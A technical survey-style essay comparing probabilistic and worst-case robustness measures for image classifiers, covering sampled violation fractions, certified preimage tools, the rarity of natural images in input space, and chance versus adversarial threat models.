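The lowest correlation is 0.39, for a certifiably trained network under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The ImageNet network Inception-v3 has correlations of 0.58 and 0.49. With only 25 images, individual correlations are uncertain. Baluta and colleagues report p-values below 0.01 throughout, but a correlation of 0.39 across 25 images has a p-value of about 0.06. The pattern across the groups is more convincing, with the highest correlations for small networks without defences, whose robustness matters least in practice.

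### Why the two radii agree

The half-space model explains the correlation. If the boundary is flat, the attack distance is the distance to the plane, and the hardness is a fixed multiple of that distance. A fraction of 0.001 means the boundary lies 3.09 standard deviations away. In a round ball, the hardness is then √d/3.09 times the attack distance, or about 9 times at MNIST size and 126 for ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels. Franceschi and colleagues showed that in a box, the multiple also depends on how evenly the network's weights are spread over the pixels. At MNIST size, it can reach about 16.

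If every image had the same multiple, the correlation would be exactly 1. The multiple can vary because the boundary is more curved near some images or because the network relies on fewer pixels for others, and this variation lowers the correlation. If the multiple and the distance vary independently and both are measured on a logarithmic scale, a correlation of 0.86 means that the multiple varies about 60% as much as the distance. At 0.49 it varies 1.8 times as much, and at 0.39, 2.4 times as much.

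Attacks that fail to find the nearest violation add to this variation. If a defence gives all images similar distances, even a small variation in the multiple may change their order. Ford and colleagues also found that an adversarially trained network departed most from the flat-boundary formula, which is consistent with the lower correlations for defended networks.

The threshold of 0.001 also contributes to the correlation, because the flat model works well for fractions of around 0.01, and 0.001 is not far below that. The correlation is therefore no evidence that fractions such as 10^−50 would rank images equally well.

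### Ranking images and ranking networks

For an ordinary network, hardness is a reasonable way to rank images from fragile to robust when gradients are unavailable. It doesn't measure the attack distance. An image with a hardness of 0.9 might have a violation at a distance of 0.1, and we can't tell without knowing the multiple that relates hardness to attack distance.

Comparing networks by hardness is riskier, although Baluta and colleagues recommend it for this too. Each of their correlations comes from images within one network, so it would not be affected if the ratio of hardness to the distance of violations differed between networks. Suppose hardness is 9 times this distance for every image in one network and 20 times for every image in another. Hardness and distance are then perfectly correlated within each network. But if violations are at distance 1 in the first network and 0.5 in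 the second, their hardness values are 9 and 10, and the measure ranks the more easily attacked network as more robust.

Baluta and colleagues illustrate a similar reversal with a drawing of two classifiers. Violations fill most of the ball around the input for the first classifier and far less of it for the second, even though the second's nearest violation is closer. They point out that the second is the better base for randomized smoothing. The fraction of violating inputs is the right quantity for that purpose, whether or not it also indicates how vulnerable a classifier is to attacks.

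Training can produce such reversals in real networks. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained 229 networks on seven datasets with 13 methods, then measured their accuracy under four attacks and their probabilistic robustness, here the probability that a random perturbation leaves the prediction correct. Adversarial training improved both but reduced accuracy on unperturbed images. Methods aimed at random perturbations improved probabilistic robustness with less loss of that accuracy, but protected less against attacks. In most cases, adversarial training did better even on random perturbations.

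*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) shows the reversal more directly. Its training method gave higher probabilistic robustness than six alternatives on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and its lead grew at larger radii. But it also gave slightly lower accuracy than standard adversarial training under the PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks, so which of these networks is more robust depends on the measure.

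The asymmetry makes sense geometrically. An attack finds the closest part of the boundary, and moving that part away from the input tends to move the surrounding boundary too, which also helps against noise. Noise mostly reaches other parts of the boundary, and those can move back while the closest part stays where it was. A high correlation among ordinary networks is therefore a poor reason to expect that training or selecting networks for a low violation fraction will make them resist attacks.

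Small pockets of violations also cause disagreement. At MNIST size, even a pocket half as wide as the region adds almost nothing to the fraction of violating inputs, so it doesn't affect the hardness. A gradient attack might find the pocket or miss it too.

### Regions that are proved safe

All these measurements rely on samples. PREMAP, the tool by Xiyue Zhang and colleagues, instead constructs parts of the region where the property provably holds.

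A ReLU unit that stays on or stays off throughout the region is linear there. For any other unit, PREMAP encloses the bent graph between two straight lines. Combining these lines through all the layers gives a linear function of the input that never exceeds the true margin. The inputs where this function is positive form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. At every point in it, the true margin is also positive, so the label is provably correct.

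A single polytope usually covers too little of the safe set. PREMAP therefore splits the region in two, either by the range of one input or by whether a chosen unit is on or off, and repeats the calculation in each part, where the bounds are tighter. The polytopes don't overlap, so their volumes can be added. Their union is an inner approximation of the safe set, which means it contains no violations but may leave out some safe inputs. The share of the region outside the union is an upper limit on the violation fraction. An outer approximation contains every safe input and perhaps some violations. It gives only a lower limit on the violation fraction, so it cannot prove that a network is safe on at least a given share of inputs.

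For an MNIST network with six layers of 100 units, Zhang and colleagues asked PREMAP to cover 75% of the safe part of a box around an image:

| Box radius | Polytopes | Share of the safe volume covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2 | 100% | 3 seconds |
| 0.07 | 40 | 76% | 29 seconds |
| 0.08 | 290 | 75% | 218 seconds |
| 0.09 | 563 | 75% | 366 seconds |

The tool has proved nothing about the uncovered quarter, which may contain no violations. The resulting upper limit on the violation fraction, about 25%, could be too high by 100 orders of magnitude.

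PREMAP also handles patches, in which a few neighbouring pixels may take any value and the rest stay fixed. On the same network, it covered all of the safe volume for a 3 by 3 pixel patch at the centre of the image, but only 43% for a 4 by 4 patch. In the corner, where pixels matter less, it covered 86% for a 7 by 7 patch.

### Convolutional networks, patches and unequal weights

Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues extended the method to convolutional networks in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025). Their version, PREMAP2, chooses more carefully which unit to split on and draws new samples when a part of the region has too few. They tested it on 32-by-32-pixel colour images, with patches from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels. The network had three convolutional layers, the first with 28,800 ReLU units.

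On traffic signs, PREMAP2 covered 90% of the safe volume within ten minutes for 70% of the patches on the convolutional network, while the original PREMAP did so for 36%. On a fully connected network with three layers of 300 units, PREMAP2 reached that coverage for 85% of the patches and PREMAP for 50%. Larger convolutional networks and transformers remain future work.

For most patches, nearly the whole volume was safe. On a speed-limit sign, the fraction of patches that changed the label was slightly higher near the digit 5, which distinguishes the sign from other speed-limit signs. Björklund and colleagues also trained a network on composite pictures with a traffic sign in one quarter and unrelated photographs in the other three. Every patch position that stood out by volume was in the quarter with the sign. In about a fifth of the pictures, no position stood out, because no sampled patch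 changed the label.

This is some of the best evidence that the volume reflects a real property of an image network, and it comes from regions with relatively few dimensions. A 3-by-3-pixel colour patch has 27 free values and a 6-by-6 patch has 108, compared with 3,072 for the whole image.

PREMAP2 can also give some inputs more weight than others. A real sticker in a dark photograph would probably be dark too, so Björklund and colleagues gave full weight to patch pixels no brighter than the photograph's brightest pixel, and progressively less to brighter ones. Unequal weights make the sample less informative, because a few heavily weighted inputs can dominate the average. The effective sample size, which accounts for this loss, was at least 30% of the actual size, so 2,000 samples were as informative as at least 600 equally weighted ones.

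Weighting would work much less well on whole images. Suppose the weight is a product of independent factors, one for each of the image's 3,072 values, and each factor has a standard deviation of only 10% of its mean. The effective sample size is then about 5 × 10^−14 of the number of samples drawn, which is less than one even for a trillion samples.

### Proved regions with sampled volumes

For image networks, PREMAP and PREMAP2 prove that the inputs inside certain polytopes are safe, but they only estimate the polytopes' volume. Computing that volume exactly takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, so both tools draw random points and count how many fall inside. Zhang and colleagues describe their guarantees as exact rather than statistical. This is true of the proof that the inputs are safe, but a claim that the polytopes fill 90% of a region is still an estimate if the volume was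 sampled. Björklund and colleagues state that their volumes are not exact and provide confidence intervals.

They calculate these intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples of the same size from the existing one and seeing how much the result varies. With 2,000 samples, the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks. But bootstrapping fails when all 2,000 points are safe, which is the case that matters most here. Every new sample is then also entirely safe, so the interval shrinks to the single value 100%, even though 2,000 safe points are compatible with a violation fraction of up to 0.15% at 95% confidence.

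In an MNIST box of radius 0.04, the leading worst-case verifier, α,β-CROWN, stopped after 267 seconds without an answer. PREMAP covered 100% of the box with two polytopes in 3 seconds, "up to sampling error". That error leaves open whether every input in the box is safe. A plane that cuts off only 0.1% of such a box can pass the centre at a distance of about 6% of the radius, and a few thousand samples could miss the part beyond it.

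A fully proved bound on the violation fraction would need proved volumes as well as proved polytopes. For whole images, it would also have to leave almost nothing uncovered, since even an uncovered share of 10^−100 could contain violations well inside the box. Among the sampling methods, splitting can estimate fractions of 10^−100, but without a guarantee. PROVERO provides a guarantee, but it relies on plain sampling, so it becomes impractical for thresholds far below 0.001.

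### Do the measurements predict failures in use?

None of these studies tested its estimates under real conditions. Webb and colleagues compared theirs with plain sampling and with a verifier, which shows that they measured the intended fraction. Baluta and colleagues compared theirs with attacks. PRBench tested networks on random perturbations, but from distributions that the researchers chose, such as uniform and Gaussian noise. The patches of Björklund and colleagues come closest to real conditions. They include one shaped like a sunbeam on a stop sign, but each of its pixels varies independently, whereas real sunlight brightens neighbouring pixels together.

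A direct test would measure the fraction of violating inputs around the same images for several networks, then check whether the networks with larger fractions make more mistakes on new camera images. The choice of radius would also matter, because in the robust-training experiment the fraction at radius 0.2 would have predicted that further training makes the network safer, but the fraction at 0.3 would have predicted the opposite.

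## Does uniform volume reflect behaviour on real images?

Because cameras do not produce images uniformly, a violation fraction describes a network's behaviour in use only if uniform samples resemble the images it will receive, or if the network behaves similarly on both. Uniform samples from the whole input box, which contains every possible image of a given size, look like television static. But samples from a small box around one photograph look like slightly grainy versions of it, and people can usually still tell what they show.

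### Photographs as a share of all possible images

Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image takes up 8 bits, enough for 256 brightness levels. This allows 2^(8 × 3,072) different images. Compression gives an estimate of how many of them resemble photographs. A lossless compression program gives each image its own code, from which it can restore the image exactly. Only about 2^(b × 3,072) codes have a length of b bits per value, so only about that many images can compress to this size. For images with d values,

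share of all possible images ≤ 2^(−(8 − b)d)

The same limit applies to volume, because each stored image represents one small cube in the continuous box.

At 3 bits per value, the share is about 10^−4624 for CIFAR-10. Current methods compress these images further. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025) lists average results for lossless compression. The last column follows from the formula.

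| Method | Bits per value | Share of all possible images |
|---|---|---|
| FLIF, a conventional image format | 4.14 | 10^−3570 |
| VDM, a diffusion model | 2.72 | 10^−4883 |
| Shen and colleagues' diffusion model | 2.57 | 10^−5021 |
| W-PCDM, a cascade of diffusion models | 2.37 | 10^−5206 |

Shen and colleagues report an estimate of 2.91 bits per value for ImageNet photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, which implies that such photographs make up about 10^−18828 of all possible images of that size.

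Cluttered photographs need more bits than simple ones, so these averages hide differences between images. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) measured individual images with a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each value in an image from the ones before it and so assigns a probability to every possible image. A probability of 2^(−bd) corresponds to b bits per value. All but 175 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images needed less than 4.5 bits per value. The probabilities of all images add up to 1, so at most 2^(4.5d) images can be below this threshold. A set that includes 98% of the test photographs therefore fills at most 10^−3237 of the box.

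Including other kinds of picture hardly changes this. A billion other kinds, each as numerous as CIFAR-10 photographs, would raise the share at 2.37 bits from 10^−5206 to 10^−5197.

Suppose a network satisfies a property on every possible image except those below the 4.5-bit threshold. It fails on 98% of real photographs, but its violation fraction over the whole box is at most 10^−3237. A second network that satisfies the property only below the threshold succeeds on 98% of real photographs, but its violation fraction is practically 1. The violation fraction over the whole box therefore places no useful limit on how often a network fails in use.

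The volume of violating inputs does not limit how robust or fragile a network can be near photographs. If every image that compresses to 2.37 bits per value is surrounded by a small box that allows changes of up to 8 brightness levels, the boxes together fill less than 10^−1426 of the input space. Whether all or none of the inputs in those boxes are violating therefore changes the violating fraction of the input space by less than 10^−1426.

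### What networks do with the rest of the box

In practice, a network might treat static and photographs similarly enough for its behaviour on static to be a guide to its behaviour on photographs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, tested this for MNIST-sized images. They trained a small convolutional network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and it reached 97.8% accuracy. The network outputs a single score, where large positive values mean confidence in one digit and large negative values mean confidence in the other.

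Uniform sampling would reveal only the most common scores, so Liu and colleagues adapted a method that physicists use to count a system's states at each energy. The sampler keeps a running estimate of how common each score is and favours moves towards rare ones, using the network's gradients to choose which pixels to change. For black-and-white images of 5 by 5 pixels, they checked the result against all 33.5 million possible images, and it matched almost exactly.

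Real digits scored between −20 and 12. Most possible images look like static and scored about −55, so the network was more confident about static than about any real digit. Images with scores near those of real digits were rarer by an estimated factor of e^2000 at a score of −20 and e^5500 at 18. The second factor cannot be right, because there are only 256^784, or about e^4347, possible images. Liu and colleagues have not proved that their sampler converges, and its estimates for full-sized images are evidently rough.

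The sampled images themselves are more convincing evidence. Liu and colleagues looked at hundreds of them and found no recognisable digit, even among images with scores typical of real digits. Images with higher scores tended to have darker backgrounds, which suggests that the network relied partly on the background.

A property such as "static never receives an extreme score" would have a violation fraction close to 1 for this network. That finding would be useful if static is a realistic input, but it would be a poor guide to the network's 97.8% accuracy. A larger network, ResNet-18, classified every test digit correctly and gave some unrecognisable images scores as extreme as −220. The sampler had not finished exploring that network, so it is too early to compare the two networks' violation fractions.

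### Inside a small box around one photograph

If each value of a CIFAR-10 image can move up or down by as many as 8 brightness levels, it has 17 possible levels. Choosing one of them at random takes log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits. By the same counting argument, images compressible to 2.37 bits per value fill at most 10^−1588 of the small box.

Almost all the images in a small box therefore also differ statistically from ordinary photographs. Photographs compress well because neighbouring pixels help to predict one another. Independent noise is unpredictable, so no lossless method can store the noisy copies in fewer than 4.09 bits per value on average, provided no values hit the limits of the brightness range. A program can easily detect noise of this size, although people barely notice it.

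Song and colleagues used this to construct a classifier that is accurate on photographs and almost useless on noisy copies. They started with a ResNet that classified 92.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Adding a random integer from −8 to 8 to every pixel value reduced its accuracy only to 87.3%. The PixelCNN assigned more than 4.5 bits per value to 9,874 of the 10,000 noisy images, compared with 175 of the originals.

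The new classifier first measures an image with the PixelCNN. If the image needs less than 4.5 bits per value, the classifier returns the ResNet's label. Otherwise it picks one of the ten labels at random, which is correct a tenth of the time. If the ResNet is equally accurate on both sides of the threshold, the new classifier's accuracy is

- on test images: 0.9825 × 92% + 0.0175 × 10% ≈ 90.6%
- on noisy images: 0.0126 × 87.3% + 0.9874 × 10% ≈ 11.0%

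On average, the ResNet mislabels about 13% of the small box's volume, and the new classifier mislabels 89%. Yet its accuracy on photographs is only 1.4 percentage points lower than the ResNet's.

Conversely, a classifier that guesses below the threshold and uses the ResNet above it would be right on about 11% of photographs and 86% of noisy copies. High accuracy on photographs therefore doesn't guarantee a small violation fraction around them, and a classifier can label most points in the small boxes correctly while misclassifying the photographs at their centres.

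These classifiers are artificial, and ordinary networks behave differently. The unmodified ResNet still classified 76% of images correctly when the noise reached 16 levels. Song and colleagues attribute this robustness to inductive bias, the tendency of a network's design and training to favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well. It is reasonable to expect an ordinary network to classify mildly noisy photographs accurately, but this expectation is based on experience with similar networks and might not hold for a very different architecture or training method.

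The construction also depends on the radius. The PixelCNN used 3.0 bits per value to encode an average clean test image. Noise of up to 4 levels allows nine possibilities for each value, which take at least 3.17 bits on average to encode, but noise of up to 3 levels requires only 2.81. Below 4 levels, the counting argument does not guarantee that noisy images are less compressible than an average clean one, so a detector would need some other sign of the noise.

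Song and colleagues hypothesized that attacks succeed mainly because they move images into regions that the training data rarely cover. Attacked images did have much lower probabilities under the PixelCNN than the originals, which supports part of this hypothesis, but random noise lowered the probabilities too. With changes of up to 8 levels, the ResNet's accuracy was 87% under random noise and 0% under the strongest attack. Being unlike the training data is therefore not enough to cause an error, and the direction of the change also matters, as it does in the half-space model.

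### Decision boundaries near the data and far from it

Burfitt and colleagues compared regions near the data with regions far from it by measuring the fraction of each that lies within a distance ε of the decision boundary. This is a violation fraction for the property "no change of up to ε alters the label", with ε between 0.0003 and 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. They drew 100,000 random points from each region and used a one-step gradient attack to test whether the boundary was within ε of each one.

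They defined three regions:

- the whole input box
- boxes around the training images, with a radius of 0.2 in most experiments
- boxes of the same radius around points on the boundary between two training images with different labels, which they located by repeatedly halving the line between the images

They trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with different rates of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting. They trained ten networks for each rate. They left out the results for the whole box because measurement noise made them less informative than the other two.

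For convolutional networks, the boundary volume near the training images was smallest at or slightly below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, the volume was smallest at a rate of about 0.3, and accuracy was highest at 0.3 and 0.4. On MNIST with one training algorithm, the volume was smallest at 0.3 and accuracy was highest at about 0.4. With another algorithm, accuracy kept rising and the volume kept falling as dropout increased. On CIFAR-10, the volume was smallest at 0.2 to 0.3, just before accuracy levelled off. The boundary volume between classes was a poorer guide to accuracy, since it generally kept rising with the dropout rate.

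This is modest evidence that volume near the data is related to accuracy. Burfitt and colleagues tested only six dropout rates. If two unrelated curves each had their best point at a random rate, the two points would be at most one step apart 44% of the time. Four approximate matches are more persuasive than one, but all the networks were small and differed only in dropout. For fully connected networks, the relationship varied by dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, the volume near the data fell steadily as dropout increased, while accuracy rose and then fell. On CIFAR-10, accuracy peaked where the boundary volume between classes was low.

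The missing whole-box results are weaker evidence than they seem. A one-step attack can only underestimate how many points are near the boundary, and Burfitt and colleagues warn that it works badly far from the data, where gradients often vanish. A better attack might have produced clearer results for the whole box. A small boundary volume also doesn't show that a network is accurate, because a network that labels every image "cat" has no decision boundary and therefore a boundary volume of zero.

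These boxes are also only loosely "near the data". At a radius of 0.2, random noise changes a typical pixel value by about 25 of the 255 brightness steps. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, Burfitt and colleagues had to reduce the radius to 0.05 to get clean results.

### Restricting the question to likely inputs

An alternative to uniform volume is to learn from data which images are likely and test the network only on those. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2026), in *VeriFlow*, do this for worst-case verification. Their method uses a flow, an invertible network F that converts points from a simple distribution into images. The space of these points is called the latent space. The flow assigns every image x a density, which measures how likely images close to x are:

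density at x = latent density at F⁻¹(x) × local volume factor

The volume factor accounts for how much F stretches or compresses space around that point. In most flows the factor varies from point to point, so a likely latent point can produce an unlikely image. VeriFlow uses only layers that keep the factor constant, so the most likely images come from a norm ball around the centre of the latent space. The ball's size determines how much probability it contains, such as 99%.

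A verifier can treat the flow and the classifier as one network and search this ball for points that cause violations. Existing verifiers can handle this because the flow is piecewise linear and the ball has flat faces. The same flow could also provide a more realistic violation fraction. One would draw latent points from the simple distribution, convert them to images and count the violations, so that likely images count for more.

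Both uses assume that the learned density is close to the real one. Abu Zaid and colleagues tested this for flows trained on MNIST digits. The distances of real digits from the centre of the latent space matched the theory well, and one can adjust the size of the ball to contain the desired share of held-out data. But the digits' directions from the centre did not match the theory. Only about half of the 784 latent coordinates were as likely to be positive as negative, and the directions decisively failed a test for even spread. The ball therefore probably includes many images that don't resemble the data.

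A proof for the ball still applies to the real digits inside it. A violation found in the ball is harder to interpret, because it may come from an image that would never occur. A violation fraction estimated by sampling latent points in the ball has the same problem.

The constraints that make VeriFlow easy to verify also make it a weak model of photographs. Its CIFAR-10 likelihood corresponds to about 5.9 bits per value, assuming the usual units, compared with 4.14 for FLIF and 2.37 for W-PCDM. A set of images that need up to 5.9 bits per value can be about 10^3250 times as large as a set that need at most 2.37. Requiring a colour photograph to be likely under VeriFlow is therefore much less restrictive than it sounds.

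Abu Zaid and colleagues demonstrated the method on handwritten zeros and a small classifier. Verifying that changes of up to 0.001 never alter the label took 3.7 seconds, about as long as checking 160 to 170 images one by one. But the verification software had trouble with the combined network, so they checked only a small box in the high-density region, containing less than 1% of the latent ball. The real share may be far smaller, because the ball is diamond-shaped, and in 784 dimensions the largest box that fits inside a diamond fills about 10^−339 of it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about running time than about the safety of likely digits.

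Other generative models, such as generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, offer simpler ways to restrict the inputs. They also turn latent points into images, so one can verify or sample a region of their latent space. However, the test ignores any relevant images that the model can't produce. Abu Zaid and colleagues add that these models provide no reliable link between a region of latent space and a probability. For example, an autoencoder's training does not ensure that rare images end up far from the centre.

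Another weakness of learned densities is that they tend to be higher for smooth, simple images than for busy, detailed ones. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) found this pattern in nearly all cases when they ranked CIFAR-10 test images by the density that various networks assigned to them. The ranking from PixelCNN++ had a correlation of 0.90 with how well the images compressed as JPEG files. The preference doesn't depend on training on many simple images. When another model, iGPT, was trained on a single complex photograph, its ranking still had a correlation of about 0.95 with that of the fully trained model.

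Generative models trained on CIFAR-10 can assign higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers, which are visually simpler, than to CIFAR-10's own test images. A region of "likely" inputs may therefore include simple pictures from other datasets and exclude cluttered photographs that the network will receive in use. Those photographs may be among the hardest to classify, so excluding them could make the network look safer than it is.

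### When unnatural inputs matter

A defender of the whole-box fraction could reply that networks do receive unnatural inputs, because sensors fail, conditions change after training, and people can construct strange images. Abu Zaid and colleagues acknowledge that restricting verification to likely inputs gives up any guarantee for the rest of the input space.

This is a good reason to test networks on unnatural inputs, but uniform sampling from the whole box rarely produces the relevant ones. Suppose a faulty camera replaces 1% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image with random ones. Describing which values changed and what they became takes about 500 extra bits. If the original photograph takes 2.37 bits per value, such images fill at most about 10^−5057 of the box, so a uniform sample will never include one. The same is true of images changed by fog, a new camera or an unfamiliar kind of object,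 because they still have a lot of structure. Uniform sampling represents only a failure that turns every value into independent random noise.

Reweighting the samples can't correct for the mismatch between uniform sampling and real use, because a typical photograph is about 10^5200 times as likely in use as under uniform sampling. Directly simulating the expected fault, such as dead pixels or a different lens, takes less computation and is more relevant.

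The small-box fraction is easier to justify, because mild random noise does occur in real cameras, but that noise is usually not uniform. Shen and colleagues list several kinds of sensor noise, including noise that depends on the amount of light, rounding errors, and isolated black and white pixels. A violation fraction for uniform noise is a reasonable approximation for rounding errors, but for the other kinds it would be better to measure violations under the sensor's own noise.

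For images that someone constructs on purpose, rarity offers no protection, and the relevant question is whether that person can find a violation.

### Inputs without a correct label

Testing a property on an unnatural input requires knowing what the network should do with it. In a small box around a photograph, the correct label is usually the photograph's, because a slightly grainy picture of a frog is still a picture of a frog. Nearly all of the whole input box is static, which has no correct label among CIFAR-10's ten classes. The property "the label is correct" is therefore undefined there, and the fraction of the box that violates it has no clear meaning.

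One solution is to use human judgement as the standard. *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data* (2023) introduces OmniInput, a framework for doing this over a model's entire input space. It samples inputs across the model's range of outputs and compares those outputs with people's answers. The paper warns that people cannot serve as the standard when their views differ greatly. Such disagreement is likely at the edges of the data, where, for example, some people might read a heavily distorted digit as a 1 and others as a 7.

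Some properties can be stated without correct labels, such as the requirement that a small change to any input never alters the output. Any network that uses more than one label must violate this requirement close to its decision boundary. The fraction of the whole box that violates it therefore measures how much static lies near the boundary, which is of little interest if the label of static doesn't matter.

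Another option is to require the network to answer "don't know" when an input is too unlike the data. That gives a correct answer for static, but we still have to decide which inputs are too unlike the data, and this decision can greatly change the measured failure rate. Suppose the classifier that Song and colleagues constructed answers "don't know", instead of guessing, whenever an image needs more than 4.5 bits per value. It fails on about 99% of the average small box if noisy photographs still require the right label, but on about 0.2% if "don't know" is acceptable for them.

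## When does the threat come from chance, and when from an adversary?

A network can be safe enough against random noise but defenceless against a person who wants it to fail. Under a chance threat model, the inputs come from a process unconnected with the network, such as sensor noise or the weather, and the risk depends on the number of inputs and the probability p that an input violates the property. Under an adversarial threat model, someone chooses the input to cause a violation, so the risk depends on whether the allowed region contains a violation and how much work it takes to find one.

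The violation fraction is the value of p for uniform noise. It also determines how many inputs an adversary who only samples uniformly at random should expect to try before finding a violation.

### The cost of finding a violation

An attacker who tries random inputs, each with probability p of success, needs 1/p tries on average. The chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np), so half of these attackers succeed within 0.69/p tries and 95% within 3/p.

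At p = 10^−9, that means about a billion tries. A billion random inputs take about 18 seconds on the small collision network that Webb and colleagues tested, and about 35 days on the ImageNet networks that Baluta and colleagues tested, at 0.003 seconds per input. An attacker who can only show pictures to a camera running at 30 frames a second would need more than a year.

Attackers who learn from each try need far fewer tries than those who guess at random. The next table uses the earlier example of a CIFAR-10-sized image with a flat decision boundary at distance 1. In a ball of radius 5, the violation fraction is 2 × 10^−29.

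| What the attacker uses | Approximate work |
|---|---|
| Random samples only | 5 × 10^28 runs of the network |
| The network's scores, through multi-level splitting | 300 million runs |
| The network's labels, with each query based on earlier answers | 60,000 runs |
| The network's gradient | one gradient computation |

Splitting, the method Webb and colleagues used to estimate p, the fraction of inputs that are violating, when it is tiny, produces violating inputs as a by-product, so it also works as an attack. Each time p falls by a factor of ten, splitting needs about 10 million more runs, whereas random sampling needs ten times as many as before.

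The attacker who sees only labels can start with much stronger noise. At radius 50, about one sample in eight is a violation. The attacker then changes one coordinate of that violation and searches the line from the original image to the changed point for the place where it crosses the boundary. Twenty halvings locate the crossing precisely. Repeating this for all 3,072 coordinates takes about 60,000 runs and determines the whole plane, including its nearest point. The number of runs depends on the number of coordinates and hardly at all on p.

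For a flat boundary, the gradient points straight at the nearest violation, however small p is. Real boundaries curve, so gradient-based attacks usually take more steps, but the computation they need still doesn't depend on p in any simple way. These attacks can also miss small pockets of violations that random sampling might find.

### Arguments for each measure

Webb and colleagues argue for estimating the probability of a violation because full verification is usually neither necessary nor achievable, and because most applications have some acceptable level of risk. For example, a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car will almost certainly make some errors and will probably be too large to verify. The manufacturer still has to decide whether the network is safe to use, and knowing that a violation exists doesn't help much.

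They concede that the distance to the nearest violation may matter more when there is "an explicit and effective adversary". The violations might then be so improbable that their method stops and reports a probability of zero.

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that worst-case robustness is too strong a requirement where nobody is trying to cause errors. Inputs close to a given one are not all equally likely, and a failure on a very unlikely one may be acceptable. They propose a requirement on pairs of inputs x and x′, both drawn from the distribution of real inputs:

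Pr( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k · ‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε

Here f is the network's output, k limits how fast the output may change, δ defines "close", and ε is the tolerated probability of failure. This condition covers the whole input distribution, while the usual tests check only the areas around selected images.

The argument is sound for inputs that arise by chance, but the definition is hard to apply to images because two independently drawn images are almost never close. For uniformly random images of MNIST size, the chance that two differ by at most 0.1 in every pixel is below 10^−565. The algorithm that Mangal and colleagues propose draws pairs and rejects those that are too far apart, so it could reject nearly all of them. They also suggest using a standard distribution when the real one is unknown, which weakens the argument that failures matter only if they are likely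 in the real world.

Baluta and colleagues defend the violation fraction even for security. They acknowledge the objection that an adversary would exploit the weakest point, so only the nearest violation should matter. Part of their reply relies on randomized smoothing, which concerns a different classifier from the one under test. Their other reasons are practical. Attacks keep improving, so a network's measured robustness depends on the attack used, and verifiers often fail on large networks. The fraction is comparatively easy to bound and doesn't depend on any attack.

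This reply shows that the fraction is convenient, but a low fraction doesn't settle the security question because it doesn't rule out a nearby violation. Sutton and colleagues call this danger apparent stability. A developer who tested their image networks only with noise would have seen no sign of the problem.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) links worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety. On this view, the two sides are mostly answering different questions, and they disagree about which one applies to a given system. The worst-case question applies when someone would gain from a failure and can influence the input. Both questions may apply to a road camera, which encounters rain and sensor noise but also signs that someone has altered. A low fraction of violating inputs and a large distance to the nearest one are then separate requirements.

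### A million cameras

For the chance threat model, whether p is small enough depends on how many inputs the network receives. One million cameras at 30 frames a second produce

1,000,000 × 30 × 3,600 = 1.08 × 10^11 frames an hour

If p = 10^−9 for every frame, the fleet would have about 108 violations an hour. Each camera would average one about every 386 days, so testing a few cameras for a month would probably find none. To keep the fleet to one violation a year, p would have to be about 10^−15.

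The same image and flat boundary as before give very different results at different noise radii:

| Noise radius | Violation fraction | Violations across the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 × 10^−29 | one in 50 trillion years |
| 10 | 1.4 × 10^−8 | 1,500 an hour |
| 20 | 0.28% | 300 million an hour |

In every row, an attacker who has the gradient needs one computation to find a violation. The attacker can also reuse that violation, so multiplying p by the number of frames no longer predicts the number of failures. The network in the first row is extremely safe under this noise but very easy to attack.

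Common testing thresholds are far too high for such a fleet. A PROVERO upper bound of 0.002 on the fraction of violating inputs would allow up to 216 violations per camera per hour. Showing by plain sampling that this fraction is below 10^−9, with 95% confidence, requires 3 billion samples without a violation. At 0.003 seconds per sample, that takes 104 days for a single image.

The same p can be more than adequate for systems that act rarely. Zhao distinguishes systems that run continuously, for which engineers specify failures per unit of time, from those that respond to occasional demands, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. With ten demands a year and p = 10^−9 per demand, we would expect one failure every 100 million years. Zhao also stresses that safety is a property of the whole system. A wrong label on one frame lasts a thirtieth of a second, and a car that combines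 many frames may not react to it.

### Correlated frames and structured noise

The figure of 108 violations an hour assumes that p is 10^−9 for every frame. If the frames are not independent, the average remains 108, but the violations can arrive in clusters. Suppose each disturbance lasts ten seconds and affects 300 consecutive frames in the same way. A ten-second episode of wrong labels would then occur about every 2.8 hours, which is rarer but probably much more dangerous than 108 separate errors an hour.

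Correlation also undermines the protection from combining frames. If a system reacts only to five wrong frames in a row, independent errors would trigger it with probability about 10^−45 for any given five frames, but the probability is still 10^−9 if all five contain the same disturbance.

The violation fraction also varies between scenes. Suppose p is 10^−3 for the scene in front of one camera and zero for the other 999,999. The average is again 10^−9, and the fleet again has 108 violations an hour, but they all occur at that one camera, about every 33 seconds. An average over a dataset can therefore hide an unusable camera.

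The assumption of uniform noise matters even more. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of more structured disturbances. Noise may be stronger in the dark parts of an image, motion blur depends on an object's speed, and temperature drift can affect all of a camera's images equally.

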